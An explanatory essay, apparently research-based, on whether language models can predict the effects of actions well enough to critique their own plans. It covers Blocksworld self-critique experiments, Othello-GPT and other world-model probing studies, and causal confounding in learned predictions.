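# Can language models predict the consequences of actions? What the answer means for models that critique their own plans

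## What it takes to judge a plan before acting on it

A language model is a neural network trained first to predict the next token of a text (a token is a word or part of one) and usually trained further afterwards. Developers now use these models to act as well as to write. An agent that runs on a language model can open web pages, edit files and send messages, and some of these actions cannot be undone, such as deleting a file that has no copy. Many agents therefore check a plan before carrying it out, and the most convenient checker is the language model that wrote the plan.

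To check a plan without trying it, a model has to predict what each action would do, so the check's value depends on how well the model predicts. Yann LeCun, who received the 2018 Turing Award and chairs the start-up AMI Labs, and Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University, both hold that language models are bad at this. If they are right, a model gains little from judging its own plans. The dispute uses a few terms, most of them older than language models.

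### Predicting a token and predicting a state

Given the tokens so far, a language model estimates the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁). During training, software compares this estimate with the token that did come next in a real document and adjusts the network to give that token a higher probability. To generate text, the software picks a token from the distribution, adds it to the end and runs the model again, a process called autoregressive generation. *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?* (Kambhampati, 2024) compares this method with older n-gram models, which predicted a word from the few words before it. It describes GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, as roughly a 3,001-gram model, which predicts each word from the 3,000 before it.

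Planning requires a different kind of prediction, which is how an action will change the state. A state is the set of facts about a situation that determine what each action would do. For a robot at a table, the state includes where each object lies and whether the gripper is empty. For an agent repairing a program, it includes the contents of the files and the versions of the libraries. The transition function T(s, a) gives the state that follows when the agent takes action a in state s, or a distribution over states if chance plays a part. A world model is anything that estimates this function by predicting the next state, or what the agent would observe next, from the current state and an action. Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026) reports that LeCun defined a world model in much the same way and said that one is worth having because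 an agent can use it to plan.

A chain of these predictions is a rollout. The model predicts ŝ₁ from the observed state s₀ and the first action, then ŝ₂ from ŝ₁ and the second action, and so on to the end of the plan. Only s₀ is observed, so if the model gets a fact wrong at step three, the fact is still wrong at step ten unless an action in between overwrites it.

A language model can serve as a world model, since people can describe states in words. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, survey systems that work this way for web pages, terminals, software tools and conversations. For a web page, the prompt describes the current page and a possible click, and the model writes out the page that should appear. They distinguish this output from an ordinary reply because it is counterfactual, meaning that it has to describe how things would change if the agent took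 the action, whether or not the agent ever takes it. They also note that descriptions are open-ended and ambiguous, and that the next state rarely has a single right description, so scoring a prediction takes some judgement.

### Propose, judge, revise, stop

In a planning system, the planner proposes a sequence of actions and the critic judges it. In self-critique, one language model does both jobs without any outside signal. Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) built such a system from GPT-4 in *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind set out a later version as a short algorithm in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*.

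The model first receives the problem, along with some solved examples, and proposes a plan. A separate prompt then gives the same model the problem and the plan to judge. Valmeekam and colleagues left the form of the critique open, while Bohnet and colleagues told the model to go through the actions in order, look up what each one requires, check whether the requirements hold, and write down the resulting state. Their critique must end in one of three verdicts: the plan is correct, it is wrong, or it does not reach the goal. They sometimes ran the critique five times and took a majority vote, counting a tie as "wrong".

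When the critic rejects a plan, the software adds the plan and the critique to the planner's prompt, and the planner writes a revision. The loop stops when the critic approves a plan or when it reaches its limit, which is 15 rounds in the GPT-4 system and ten revisions in the DeepMind one. At its limit, the DeepMind algorithm returns the last plan whether or not the critic approved it.

Only the critic's verdict can end the loop early. The critic can accept a wrong plan, which the agent then acts on (a false acceptance), or reject a correct plan, which the planner then replaces (a false rejection). A sound verifier is a program that accepts a plan only if the plan is correct under the stated rules, so it never makes a false acceptance. Both teams scored the final plans with a sound verifier named VAL, but when they tested self-critique, they kept VAL's verdicts on those plans out of the loop.

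### A valid plan, worked by hand

"Correct" has an exact meaning in classical planning, the branch of the field where actions have certain effects and the planner knows the full state. Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues (2022), in *PlanBench*, a set of planning tests for language models, use the standard definitions. A state is a set of facts. Each action a has preconditions pre(a), which must hold before anyone can take it, a set add(a) of facts that it makes true, and a set del(a) of facts that it makes false. Starting from s₀, a plan a₁, …, aₙ is valid for a goal G if

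pre(aᵢ) ⊆ sᵢ₋₁ for every i, where sᵢ = (sᵢ₋₁ \ del(aᵢ)) ∪ add(aᵢ), and G ⊆ sₙ.

A plan is valid if each action's preconditions hold in the state left by the previous action and the last state satisfies the goal. Researchers usually write planning problems in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, which Drew McDermott and colleagues designed in 1998 for a planning competition. One part of a PDDL description lists the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. The other part gives the objects, the initial state and the goal.

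The best-known test domain is Blocksworld, in which a hand moves blocks one at a time to reach a required stacking. A block is clear if nothing sits on it and the hand is not holding it. Four actions make up the whole domain, here in the form that Bohnet and colleagues gave their models:

| Action | Preconditions | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty |
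| Put down X | The hand holds X | X is clear; X is on the table; the hand is empty | The hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty | The hand holds X; Y is clear | X is on Y; X is clear; the hand is empty |

Suppose that block A sits on block B, that B and C stand on the table, and that the hand is empty. The goal is to have B on C. Here is a plan:

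1. Unstack A from B.
2. Pick up B.
3. Stack B on C.

The plan reads well but fails at step 2. It is meant to remove A, which is in the way, and then move B to where it has to go. Step 1 works because A is on B, A is clear and the hand is empty. After step 1, B is clear, B and C are still on the table, and the hand holds A. Step 2 requires B to be clear and on the table, which it is, but it also requires an empty hand, and the hand is still holding A.

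Putting A down between the first two steps repairs the plan. The hand is then empty and all three blocks are clear on the table, so the hand can pick up B and stack it on C, which achieves the goal. Stacking A on C instead of putting it down fails, although it looks like just as natural a repair. It also empties the hand, which can then pick up B, but the final action needs C to be clear and A is sitting on it, so the mistake at step two doesn't cause a failure until step four.

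In both faulty plans, each line is a legal kind of move and the order seems sensible. One fails because the hand holds A, and the other because C is not clear. Neither fact is written in the plan, so a reader has to work out the state after each move to find it.

Bohnet and colleagues give a longer example from their own loop, with five blocks. The model's first plan has twelve actions, and the critic rejects it at the ninth, which picks up a block that the sixth action had covered. The second plan also fails at its ninth action, again because of a block that the plan itself had put in the way. The third fails at its seventh, where the hand tries to pick up from the table a block that has been on another block since the start. The critic finally approves an eight-action plan, which is valid, though its last two actions lift a block and put it back where it was. While checking this plan, the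 critic lists the same block as both clear and not clear after the sixth action, but the contradiction does no harm because no later action depends on that block.

Blocksworld suits this kind of research because a program can check every verdict on a plan. It is also easier in one respect, because the prompt fully specifies how each action changes the blocks and the critic only has to apply those rules. A model that fails at Blocksworld therefore fails even with the rules supplied. An agent on an unfamiliar website isn't given such rules. Checking Blocksworld plans well shows that a model can compute states from written rules, but it is weaker evidence that the model can predict the effects of actions when nobody has written them down.

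### The argument in four premises

The case against self-critique comes in several versions. Put together, they make an argument with four premises:

1. Training on text teaches a model what people write, not what state will follow an action.
2. So the model's predictions of what actions do are unreliable, above all for unfamiliar actions and long plans.
3. Judging a plan needs those predictions.
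4. When planner and critic are one model, the critic repeats the planner's mistakes.

The conclusion is that self-critique adds little.

The argument depends mainly on premises 2 and 3. If judging a plan takes predictions and the predictions are unreliable, then the verdicts are unreliable too, whoever wrote the plan. An unreliable critic might still catch some of the planner's mistakes if their errors fell in different places, but according to premise 4, they don't. Premise 1 is meant to explain premise 2, but either could be true without the other. Researchers can measure how well a model predicts the effects of actions whatever the explanation turns out to be. Premise 1 also describes only the first stage of training, and developers now go on to train models on tasks where a program checks the outcome.

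In Blocksworld, premise 3 follows from the definition of a valid plan. To limit credit for lucky guesses, Valmeekam and colleagues designed the PlanBench verification task so that a model that rejects a plan must also name either the first action that cannot run and one of its unmet preconditions, or a goal condition that the plan leaves unmet. Outside such domains, the premise holds less strictly. For example, an experienced administrator may reject a plan for a database upgrade because it has no backup step, without simulating anything. The premise does apply to faults that arise when one action spoils the conditions for another. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argue that such faults are why a language model's plan can look reasonable to a lay reader and still fail in execution.

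A long-standing argument for the opposite conclusion is that, for many problems, checking an answer takes far less work than finding one. Checking a Blocksworld plan takes one pass through its actions, while finding the shortest plan is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast on all large cases. A model too weak to find good plans might therefore still be able to recognise them. Kambhampati answers that the comparison holds for systems that actually carry out the computation. In his view, a language model reconstructs likely text from its training data, which he calls approximate retrieval, and how hard a problem is to compute does not affect how well a model retrieves. His reply depends on that description of what models do being correct, and the description is itself a form of premise 1.

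LeCun holds the first three premises in a strong form. *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (Nam, 2026) reports that he told a Seoul audience in October 2026 that language models do not reliably predict the consequences of actions. He also says that current AI mostly replays what people already know, but *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports that he exempts mathematics and software development from this second claim.

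Kambhampati and colleagues focus on the critic, and conclude that a language model should propose plans and a sound external verifier should judge them. They gave the same advice for o1, OpenAI's first model trained to reason at length before answering. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024) describes o1 as still fallible and without guarantees.

Bohnet and colleagues challenge the conclusion most directly. They report that self-critique alone raised a 2024 model's accuracy on Blocksworld from 49.8% to 89.3%. Their critic has to write out the state after every action, so they dispute premise 2, at least where the prompt supplies the rules, but not premise 3.

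## What predicting text teaches a model about the state of the world

Premise 1 of the argument against self-critique was that text teaches a model what people write, not what actions do. Working out what the training procedure rewards can settle part of this claim. The rest depends on what networks learn to compute, which requires experiments to determine.

### What the loss rewards

The quantity that training on text lowers is the cross-entropy loss, an average over every position in a document. For a text of N tokens, measured in bits, it is

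L = −(1/N) Σₙ log₂ P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁).

If the model gave a token probability 1/2 before it appeared, that token adds one bit to the sum. A token with probability 1/100 adds 6.6 bits, and one that the model was certain of adds nothing. Over a large body of text, the expected loss has two parts:

expected loss = H(text) + D(text ‖ model).

H, the entropy of the text, is the unpredictability that would remain even for a perfect predictor, so training cannot reduce it. D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the real ones and is zero only when they match. A model therefore reaches the lowest possible loss when it gives every token exactly the probability with which it follows the preceding text.

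Nothing in the loss refers to the state of the world. The state matters only through its effect on the words. If s stands for the situations that the text so far might describe, then

P(next token | text) = Σₛ P(s | text) · P(next token | s, text).

A network could compute the left side by following the right side, estimating the situation and then what a writer would put next in it. It could also get the same number, and so the same loss, from regularities among words without estimating s. Distinguishing two states doesn't lower the loss if they always lead to the same words, and lowers it only slightly if they rarely lead to different ones. Suppose some fact decides one token in 10,000, and knowing it raises the probability of that token from 1/2 to 1. Learning the fact then lowers the average loss by 0.0001 bits per token, even if an agent's whole plan depends on it.

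### How texts differ from the world they describe

People write in ways that may create a gap between text and the state of the world. They leave out what their readers already know. A recipe writer tells the cook to crack two eggs into a bowl, but doesn't add that the shells are now empty. People also report selectively, so newspapers cover the flight that crashed and not the thousands that landed. They often write with hindsight, too. Someone writing about a failed project already knows how it ended and chooses details that lead up to the failure, but a plan that nobody has carried out has no such clues. People also choose their actions for reasons, which distorts what texts show about the effects of those actions.

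Wording adds another difficulty, because people can describe the same state in many ways. Suppose a document reads "the glass shattered". A model that put nearly all its probability on "broke" can incur as much loss on "shattered" as one that put it on "bounced", though only the second was wrong about the glass. A model can therefore lower its loss a lot by learning how people phrase things, while still getting the state wrong.

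*Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "surface statistics" for a common worry about language models, that they memorise a long list of correlations that do not reflect the process behind the text. These correlations could work well on familiar material and fail in situations unlike the training data, where an agent would most need to check its plan.

### Why good prediction might require a model of the world

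Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and then its chief scientist, gave the opposite view in a 2023 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said that predicting the next token well means understanding the reality that led to its creation. His best-known illustration is a detective novel in which the detective names the culprit on the last page. Any character's name would be grammatical there, so knowledge of phrasing helps very little. To put a high probability on the right name, a reader has to have followed the state of the story, including who was where, who knew what and who lied.

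Sutskever has also put the argument in terms of compression. Software can use a predictor to compress a file, storing each token in about −log₂ P bits, where P is the probability the predictor gave that token, so a lower loss means a smaller file. According to The Decoder, he said in a talk that stronger compressors find more of the structure that data share. The theoretical limit on compression is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data, known as the data's Kolmogorov complexity. A rule that accounts for a million texts takes up less space than a list of their separate regularities, so training a model to compress the texts pushes it towards finding the rule.

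Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that predicting text is harder than writing it. He supposes that the internet contains a list in which each entry gives the product of two prime numbers and then the two primes. Anyone can write such a list by picking primes and multiplying them, but a model predicting it from left to right has to factor each product, which is far harder for large numbers. Similarly, a scientist writing the results section of a paper reports what the experiment showed, but a model predicting that section has to anticipate the results. Training a model to predict text can therefore reward abilities beyond those of the people who wrote it.

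This is a strong answer to anyone who thinks that predicting text could only ever teach phrasing, but it is weaker as an account of what models have learned, because a loss can reward an ability that no network acquires. In Yudkowsky's own example, the loss rewards factoring large products, but he takes it as obvious that GPT will not learn to do so. Some readers of the essay objected that one can infer little from the minimum of a loss about how close a particular network will come to it. Sutskever has since qualified his optimism, saying in *Ilya Sutskever*, his second interview with Patel (November 2025), that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

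Both cases are compatible with the training objective. A perfect predictor would reflect the state of the world wherever it affects the words, and an imperfect one might do so anywhere from almost always to hardly ever. Scott Alexander makes a related point in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, where he calls the emphasis on next-token prediction a confusion of levels. Training optimises token prediction, but we can't infer from that what happens inside the trained network, so researchers have looked for representations of the state there.

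### Othello-GPT

The best-known attempt used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board, and each new disc flips any line of the opponent's discs trapped between it and another disc of the player's colour. A disc can change colour many times, so a list of moves doesn't directly show what the board looks like.

Li and colleagues trained a small eight-layer GPT only on lists of moves. Its vocabulary had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc, and it was given neither the rules nor a picture of the board. They trained one version on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they trained another version on data that left out every game starting with one particular move of the four possible openings, a quarter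 of all games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02%.

They then used probes to look for the board inside the network. A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict some fact from a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. These probes predicted whether each square was black, white or empty. At the best layer, the probe misclassified about 1.7% of squares. The same kind of probe misclassified about 26% on a network with random weights, so most of the board information it detected in the trained network came from training.

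A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about the board, but the network might not use it. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the activations partway through the network's computation until the probe's output showed a board with one disc's colour changed, then let the computation finish. If the network was using the board information, its predictions should have changed to the moves that were legal on the edited board. Without editing, the predictions differed from those moves by an average of 2.68 errors, counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed. With editing, the average fell to 0.12. It fell just as much for boards that no legal game could produce, so the network is very unlikely to have been recalling positions from its training.

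These probes had to be nonlinear, so they did some computation of their own, which left doubt about how much of the board was in the network and how much the probe had worked out. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, removed most of that doubt. A linear probe, which only takes weighted sums of the activations, had reached about 75% accuracy at classifying squares as black, white or empty. It reached 99.6% when the labels were instead "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move. They could also edit the network's representation of the board by adding a single direction to the activations at each layer, which cut the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on a one-layer version of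 the network.

Othello-GPT is a counterexample to the strongest form of premise 1. It was trained only to predict the next token, yet it built and used a representation of the board state, which never appeared in its data. But Nanda and colleagues found that it did not always depend on that representation. From about the thirtieth move, the network often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where the full board became readable. Late in a game there are few empty squares and most of them are legal moves, so a simpler rule may be enough. Editing the board representation still changed late-game predictions, which suggests that the network had several ways of reaching an answer and used the board in only some of them.

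### Testing for state from the outside

Legal moves and probes are lenient tests of whether a model tracks the state of the world. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this for legal moves with a variant of Connect Four. Two players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full, and a move is legal if its column has room. A model that always gives each column probability 1/7 uses no information about the board, but if the columns are 1,000 discs high, it predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states.

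A model that predicts exactly the right set of legal tokens after every possible sequence has provably recovered the whole system of states. The Connect Four example shows that a model can be nearly perfect at this without coming close to recovering that system. This is a problem for Sutskever's argument, because real models are at best nearly perfect.

Their own tests rely on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages. It covers systems with a finite number of states and fixed rules for moving between them. Two histories that lead to the same state must allow exactly the same continuations. If they lead to different states, at least one continuation must be possible after one history and impossible after the other, though it may take many steps for the difference to show. This gives two questions to ask of a model:

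- Compression: after two histories that end in the same state, does the model allow the same continuations?
- Distinction: after two histories that end in different states, does the model find the continuations that tell them apart?

Neither test involves looking inside the network. A continuation counts as allowed if the model gives each of its tokens a probability above a small threshold, 1% in the main experiments.

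They applied the tests to networks trained on routes through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Each training sequence gave an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". The state is the current intersection and the destination. One network learned from shortest routes, a second from shortest routes on maps with randomly altered street lengths, and a third from random walks. The networks learned to navigate well. For new pairs of places, 97% of the first network's routes were the shortest possible.

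| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes, no detours | Valid routes, 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 0.10 | 0.20 | 99% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 100% | 92% | 0.05 | 0.24 | 96% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 0.50 | 1.00 | 99% | 100% |

A perfect map would score 1 on both compression and distinction. The networks trained on shortest routes scored far below that, even though a probe could usually read the current intersection from their activations. The street map the team drew from the third network's routes contained streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that do not exist. Occasional errors don't explain this, because when the team randomly corrupted correct routes at the network's own error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real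 one.

The last column shows the practical effect when the networks are forced to take detours. At each turn, with a probability of 10%, the researchers replaced the network's choice with another legal direction and let it carry on from there. A driver who knows the map would find another way, but the networks trained on shortest routes almost always failed. Detours at only 1% of turns cut the first network's success rate to 69%. An agent is in a similar position whenever an action has an unexpected result.

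The third network, which was trained on random walks, learned the most about the map, probably because random walks show what every turn does from every place, including turns that nobody heading somewhere would take. It also had more data than the others, which may explain some of its advantage. But the second network was the same size and trained on 31 million routes, and it did no better than the first. Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in Othello-GPT. The version trained on random games passed both tests, while the version trained on championship games failed them and broke down when forced to play moves other than those it rated most likely. The championship version had far fewer games to learn from, which may account for some of the difference. Most text is more like the championship games than the random ones, because people write it for a purpose.

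The study also tested language models of the time on puzzles about three people and three seats. The state in these puzzles is the set of seating arrangements that the clues still allow. GPT-4 solved every puzzle whose clues fixed the answer, but scored only 0.21 on compression. Given two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. GPT-4 is now an old model, and its scores are weak evidence about current models, but they show that a model can answer every question of one kind correctly without keeping a consistent account of the underlying state.

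### Orbits without the force law

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) later tested whether a model uses the state when it learns something new. They trained a network with 109 million parameters on the positions of planets in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions had an R² above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect agreement. In Newton's mechanics, the bodies' masses, relative positions and relative velocities determine everything that happens next, so these quantities make up the state.

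The researchers then trained copies of the network further on small sets of examples whose answers depended only on the state, and looked at how each copy generalised to new cases. If the network organised its knowledge by state, the copies should have given similar answers for similar states and different answers for different ones, but they often did the reverse.

They also trained the model further to predict the force of gravity on each planet, and used software to search for a formula that matched its answers. Newton's law makes the force proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance between them. The software found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was close to Newton's law. One was cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not contain the distance. When they instead gave the true state to a simple statistical method, the same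 search recovered Newton's law every time.

The Othello experiments showed more clearly than the planetary ones what the networks had learned instead. When the team trained networks to write out the board, they often got squares wrong, but the legal moves on the wrong board frequently matched those on the real one. The networks also tended to treat different boards alike when the same moves were legal on both. We would expect this from the loss, since two boards with the same legal moves require the same prediction at the next step. This matters for planning because the two boards may require different predictions a few steps later.

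This is compatible with the probes that recovered the board almost perfectly, because a probe tests whether information is present in the activations, while Vafa and colleagues tested whether a network relies on it when generalising from a few examples. Their results are also consistent with the network having partial knowledge of the board. Given many examples, a network first trained to predict Othello moves identified which colour had more discs with 95.6% accuracy, compared with 75.4% for the same network without that earlier training.

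*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the planetary failure to the way the 2025 study turned positions into tokens. The study divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own token, so the network started training with no information about which bins were close together in space. Training only partly corrected this, and without an accurate representation of distance, the network had little chance of finding a law that depends on it.

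Liu and colleagues fixed the problem by training networks on continuous coordinates, but this did not produce Newton's law either. With the last 100 positions as input, a network represented the dimensions of the planet's elliptical orbit almost perfectly (R² of about 0.998) and the force less well (about 0.9). This is roughly Johannes Kepler's description of the planets, which gives the shape of their orbits but not the cause. When the input was cut to the last two positions, the network represented the force almost perfectly (0.999) and the ellipse less well. Two positions are enough to give the planet's location and velocity, so this network had to work from the current state.

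The network that fitted ellipses predicted better because using more positions averages out noise, so training that rewards prediction alone would favour it. But an ellipse describes the orbit of an undisturbed planet. If a passing star pulled the planet off course, the fitted curve would be wrong from then on, while a network that computes forces could in principle account for the new pull. Liu and colleagues suspect that generalising far beyond the training data depends on learning the mechanism, though they did not test this.

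These networks were all small, and each learned from a single kind of sequence. Language models are also trained on physics textbooks, so their failures may differ. Vafa and colleagues ran a small trial with three reasoning models from 2025: OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They gave each model 450 positions from a planet's orbit, with the force at ten of them, and asked it to predict the force at the rest. Most results were poor. But they didn't tell the models that the numbers were forces, so the trial tested whether the models would recognise gravity unprompted, which is harder than applying a law they have been told to use.

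### State tracking in large language models

Most research on whether language models can track the state of the world has used short stories about objects being moved. A typical story lists what is in several boxes and describes some moves, and the model then has to predict the contents of one box. In 2023, Najoung Kim and Sebastian Schuster found that models trained only on text failed at this task, even with 175 billion parameters, and that only GPT-3.5, which had extra training on code, showed any success. *Entity tracking emerges in sub-billion parameter language models and exceeds human performance* (2026) reports that the ability appears in models with fewer than a billion parameters, and that models outperform people at following naturalistic stories. The early failures therefore did not reflect a fixed limit on what a model can learn from text.

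Correct answers don't show how a model reaches them. It might update a representation of all the boxes after each sentence, or it might retrieve the relevant facts from earlier text only when asked about a particular box. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) compares these possibilities in three open models, the largest being Llama-3.1-70B. If a model updates as it reads, a probe should be able to find every object's location before any question is asked; otherwise, it should find only the contents of the box in question. The study describes the tracking as non-incremental, which is consistent with retrieving the facts when asked.

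A probe that reads activations from many sentences of a longer story could piece the state together itself, so its success wouldn't show that the model had done so. To address this, *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations* (2026) reconstructs the state after every sentence of a story and tracks how much of the text each decoder can draw on. This separates the information contained at a single point in the model from information that emerges only when several points are combined.

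Premise 1 is too strong as a general claim, because networks trained only to predict sequences can learn to represent the state that underlies those sequences. How much of the state they represent depends on the training data and on whether the state affects the next token. Even a state that a probe can read may have little effect on what the model does, as the taxi networks' performance on detours showed. Most of the direct evidence comes from small or open models, because outside researchers cannot examine the activations of the leading companies' systems.

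The on-demand pattern can cause a critic to miss errors in a plan. The faulty Blocksworld plan in the previous section failed because the hand was still holding block A at step 2. A model that reads such a plan and gives an immediate verdict may never work this out, because the prompt contains no question about the hand. An instruction to write out the state after every action, like the one Bohnet and colleagues gave their critic, makes the model state what the hand is holding at each step. Sutskever said something similar in his 2023 interview with Patel: models were bad at reasoning through many steps silently but quite good when allowed to think out loud.

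## Why reading about an action differs from taking it

Premise 1 also has a causal version, which would hold even for a model that predicted text perfectly. The reasons people take an action often also affect the outcome. A model trained on text learns how often an outcome follows a reported action, written P(outcome | action). A planner needs the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action whether or not the usual reasons apply. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this as P(outcome | do(action)) and calls setting an action from outside an intervention.

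### A drug that looks harmful

The two probabilities can differ widely, as in this invented example. A hospital has treated 2,000 patients, half of them severely ill. Its doctors gave a drug to 90% of the severe cases and 10% of the mild ones.

| Patients | Given the drug | Recovered | Not given it | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 900 | 450 (50%) | 100 | 30 (30%) |
| Mild | 100 | 95 (95%) | 900 | 810 (90%) |
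| All | 1,000 | 545 (54.5%) | 1,000 | 840 (84%) |

The drug helps both groups, but in the bottom row the patients who took it did much worse. Most of them were severely ill to begin with, while most of those who went without it had a mild case. To find out what would happen if everyone took the drug, we have to weight the two groups by their share of all patients:

P(recovery | do(drug)) = 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 95% = 72.5%

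P(recovery | do(no drug)) = 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 90% = 60%

Of the patients who actually took the treatment, 90% were in the group with a 50% rate and 10% were in the group with a 95% rate, so the overall rate in the records is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 95% = 54.5%.

Suppose a ranker, a critic that orders several plans, compares treating everyone with treating no one. If it uses the recovery rates in the bottom row, it ranks treating no one higher, by 84% to 54.5%. But only 600 of the next 1,000 patients would recover if no one were treated, compared with 725 if everyone were. The ranker already predicts the records exactly, so further training to predict them would not correct this error.

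The error disappears once severity is in the context. Among severe cases in the records, 50% recover with the drug and 30% without it. Intervening would produce the same rates, because nothing else in the example affects both the doctors' choice and the recovery. Severity is a confounder, a factor that influences both the action and the outcome. A model can allow for a confounder that the text mentions, but people often leave out their reasons for acting.

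This problem has arisen in medicine. *Causal Probabilistic Programming via Magmadic Do-Notation* (2026) describes a 1986 study in which open surgery seemed slightly less successful than a closed method. In 1994, two statisticians pointed out that this was a case of Simpson's paradox, in which a comparison reverses when groups are combined.

Collecting more records does not solve the problem in general. *CIDER-FM* (2026) describes two systems with the same three variables. In the first, Z affects T and T affects Y. In the second, Y affects T and T affects Z. Setting T changes Y only in the first system, but both systems produce the same distribution of records, so no amount of observation can distinguish them. An experiment that sets Z at random can distinguish them, because Y will change only in the first system.

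### When a model takes a stated action for an observed one

Language models make this mistake. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, asked GPT-4o-mini to play a shopper and decide whether to buy each of 40 grocery products, at prices from zero to twice the normal price. They put the same questions to about 1,000 Americans. The people bought less as the price rose, but the simulated shoppers bought most at mid-range prices and less at both ends, even after the researchers left out the price of zero.

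To see why, Gui and Toubia asked the model to fill in other facts about the scene. When they stated a higher price, the model also gave a higher price for the competing product, a higher price at the shopper's last visit and a later expiry date. Those facts go together in a real shop, where a low price may mean the food is about to expire. But Gui and Toubia had set the prices themselves, so the expiry date should have stayed the same.

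Adding details about the shopper, such as age and income, to the prompt improved the results. But when the prompt also fixed the competitor's price, the simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than the rival and never when it cost more. Telling the model that the price had been drawn at random worked better. It reduced the average error by between 1% and more than 60% in every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1 and including reasoning models. Some of this gain may have come from another change to the prompt, which told the model to act as an expert on customer behaviour instead of as a customer.

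### Mistaking one's own action for evidence

The same confusion can arise when a model chooses the actions itself. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with two boxes, one holding a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records that show which box the expert opened and what was inside, but not what the expert knew. In these records every opened box contains a prize, so the model correctly learns that opening a box means finding a prize.

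Now the model has to choose. It doesn't know where the prize is, so it picks a box at random. It then predicts a prize with certainty, whichever box it picked, because in its training data someone who opened that box always had good reason to. If h stands for the location of the prize, the model computes

P(prize | open box 1) = Σₕ P(prize | h, open box 1) · P(h | open box 1) = 1,

when it should compute

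P(prize | do(open box 1)) = Σₕ P(prize | h, open box 1) · P(h) = 1/2.

The two lines differ only in the last factor. Opening the box counts as evidence about where the prize is in the first line but not in the second, because the model chose the box without knowing where the prize was. Ortega and colleagues call the mistake of treating one's own choice as evidence a self-delusion.

A program that mistakes its own actions for an expert's may not correct the error with more experience. In one experiment, a simulated slot machine had five arms, one of which paid out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert pulled the best arm with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.1. A program imitated this expert for 20 rounds without knowing which arm was best. In three runs, it treated its own earlier pulls as the expert's, and two of the three settled on a wrong arm. One of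 those two pulled arm 3 nineteen times and got five payouts. In three other runs, the program treated its pulls as interventions, and by the end all three were mostly pulling the best arm.

The first program learned so little from failure because it treated its own pulls as an expert's choices. Suppose it pulls arm 3 and gets nothing. The missing payout should cut the odds that arm 3 is best, compared with arm 1, to a third of what they were (0.25/0.75). But treating the pull as an expert's choice multiplies the same odds by six (0.6/0.1). The net effect is to double the odds, so each failed pull makes the program more confident in the arm.

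A language model is in a similar position whenever it reads its own output. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) gives the example of a model that doesn't know who wrote a research paper and guesses "Maxwell". That guess is now part of the text the model uses to predict the next words. People who name an author in their writing usually know who it is, so the model continues as though Maxwell were the author.

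The delusion disappears if the model's context includes the hidden fact. Ortega and colleagues expect it to be small when the context reveals most of what an expert would know, and to matter most when the context is ambiguous and the model has no way to get more information.

### Why a confident plan can mislead a critic

Ortega and colleagues' argument suggests how a critic could go wrong, though they did not study critics. Suppose an agent plans to delete a database's old customer table and then import the new one. A human administrator who writes such a plan has usually made sure there is a backup. Say 95% of administrators who write this plan have one, while only 60% of all databases do. A critic that reads the agent's plan as it would read a human's will put the chance of a backup at 95%. If the planner was a language model that never checked for a backup, the right figure is 60%.

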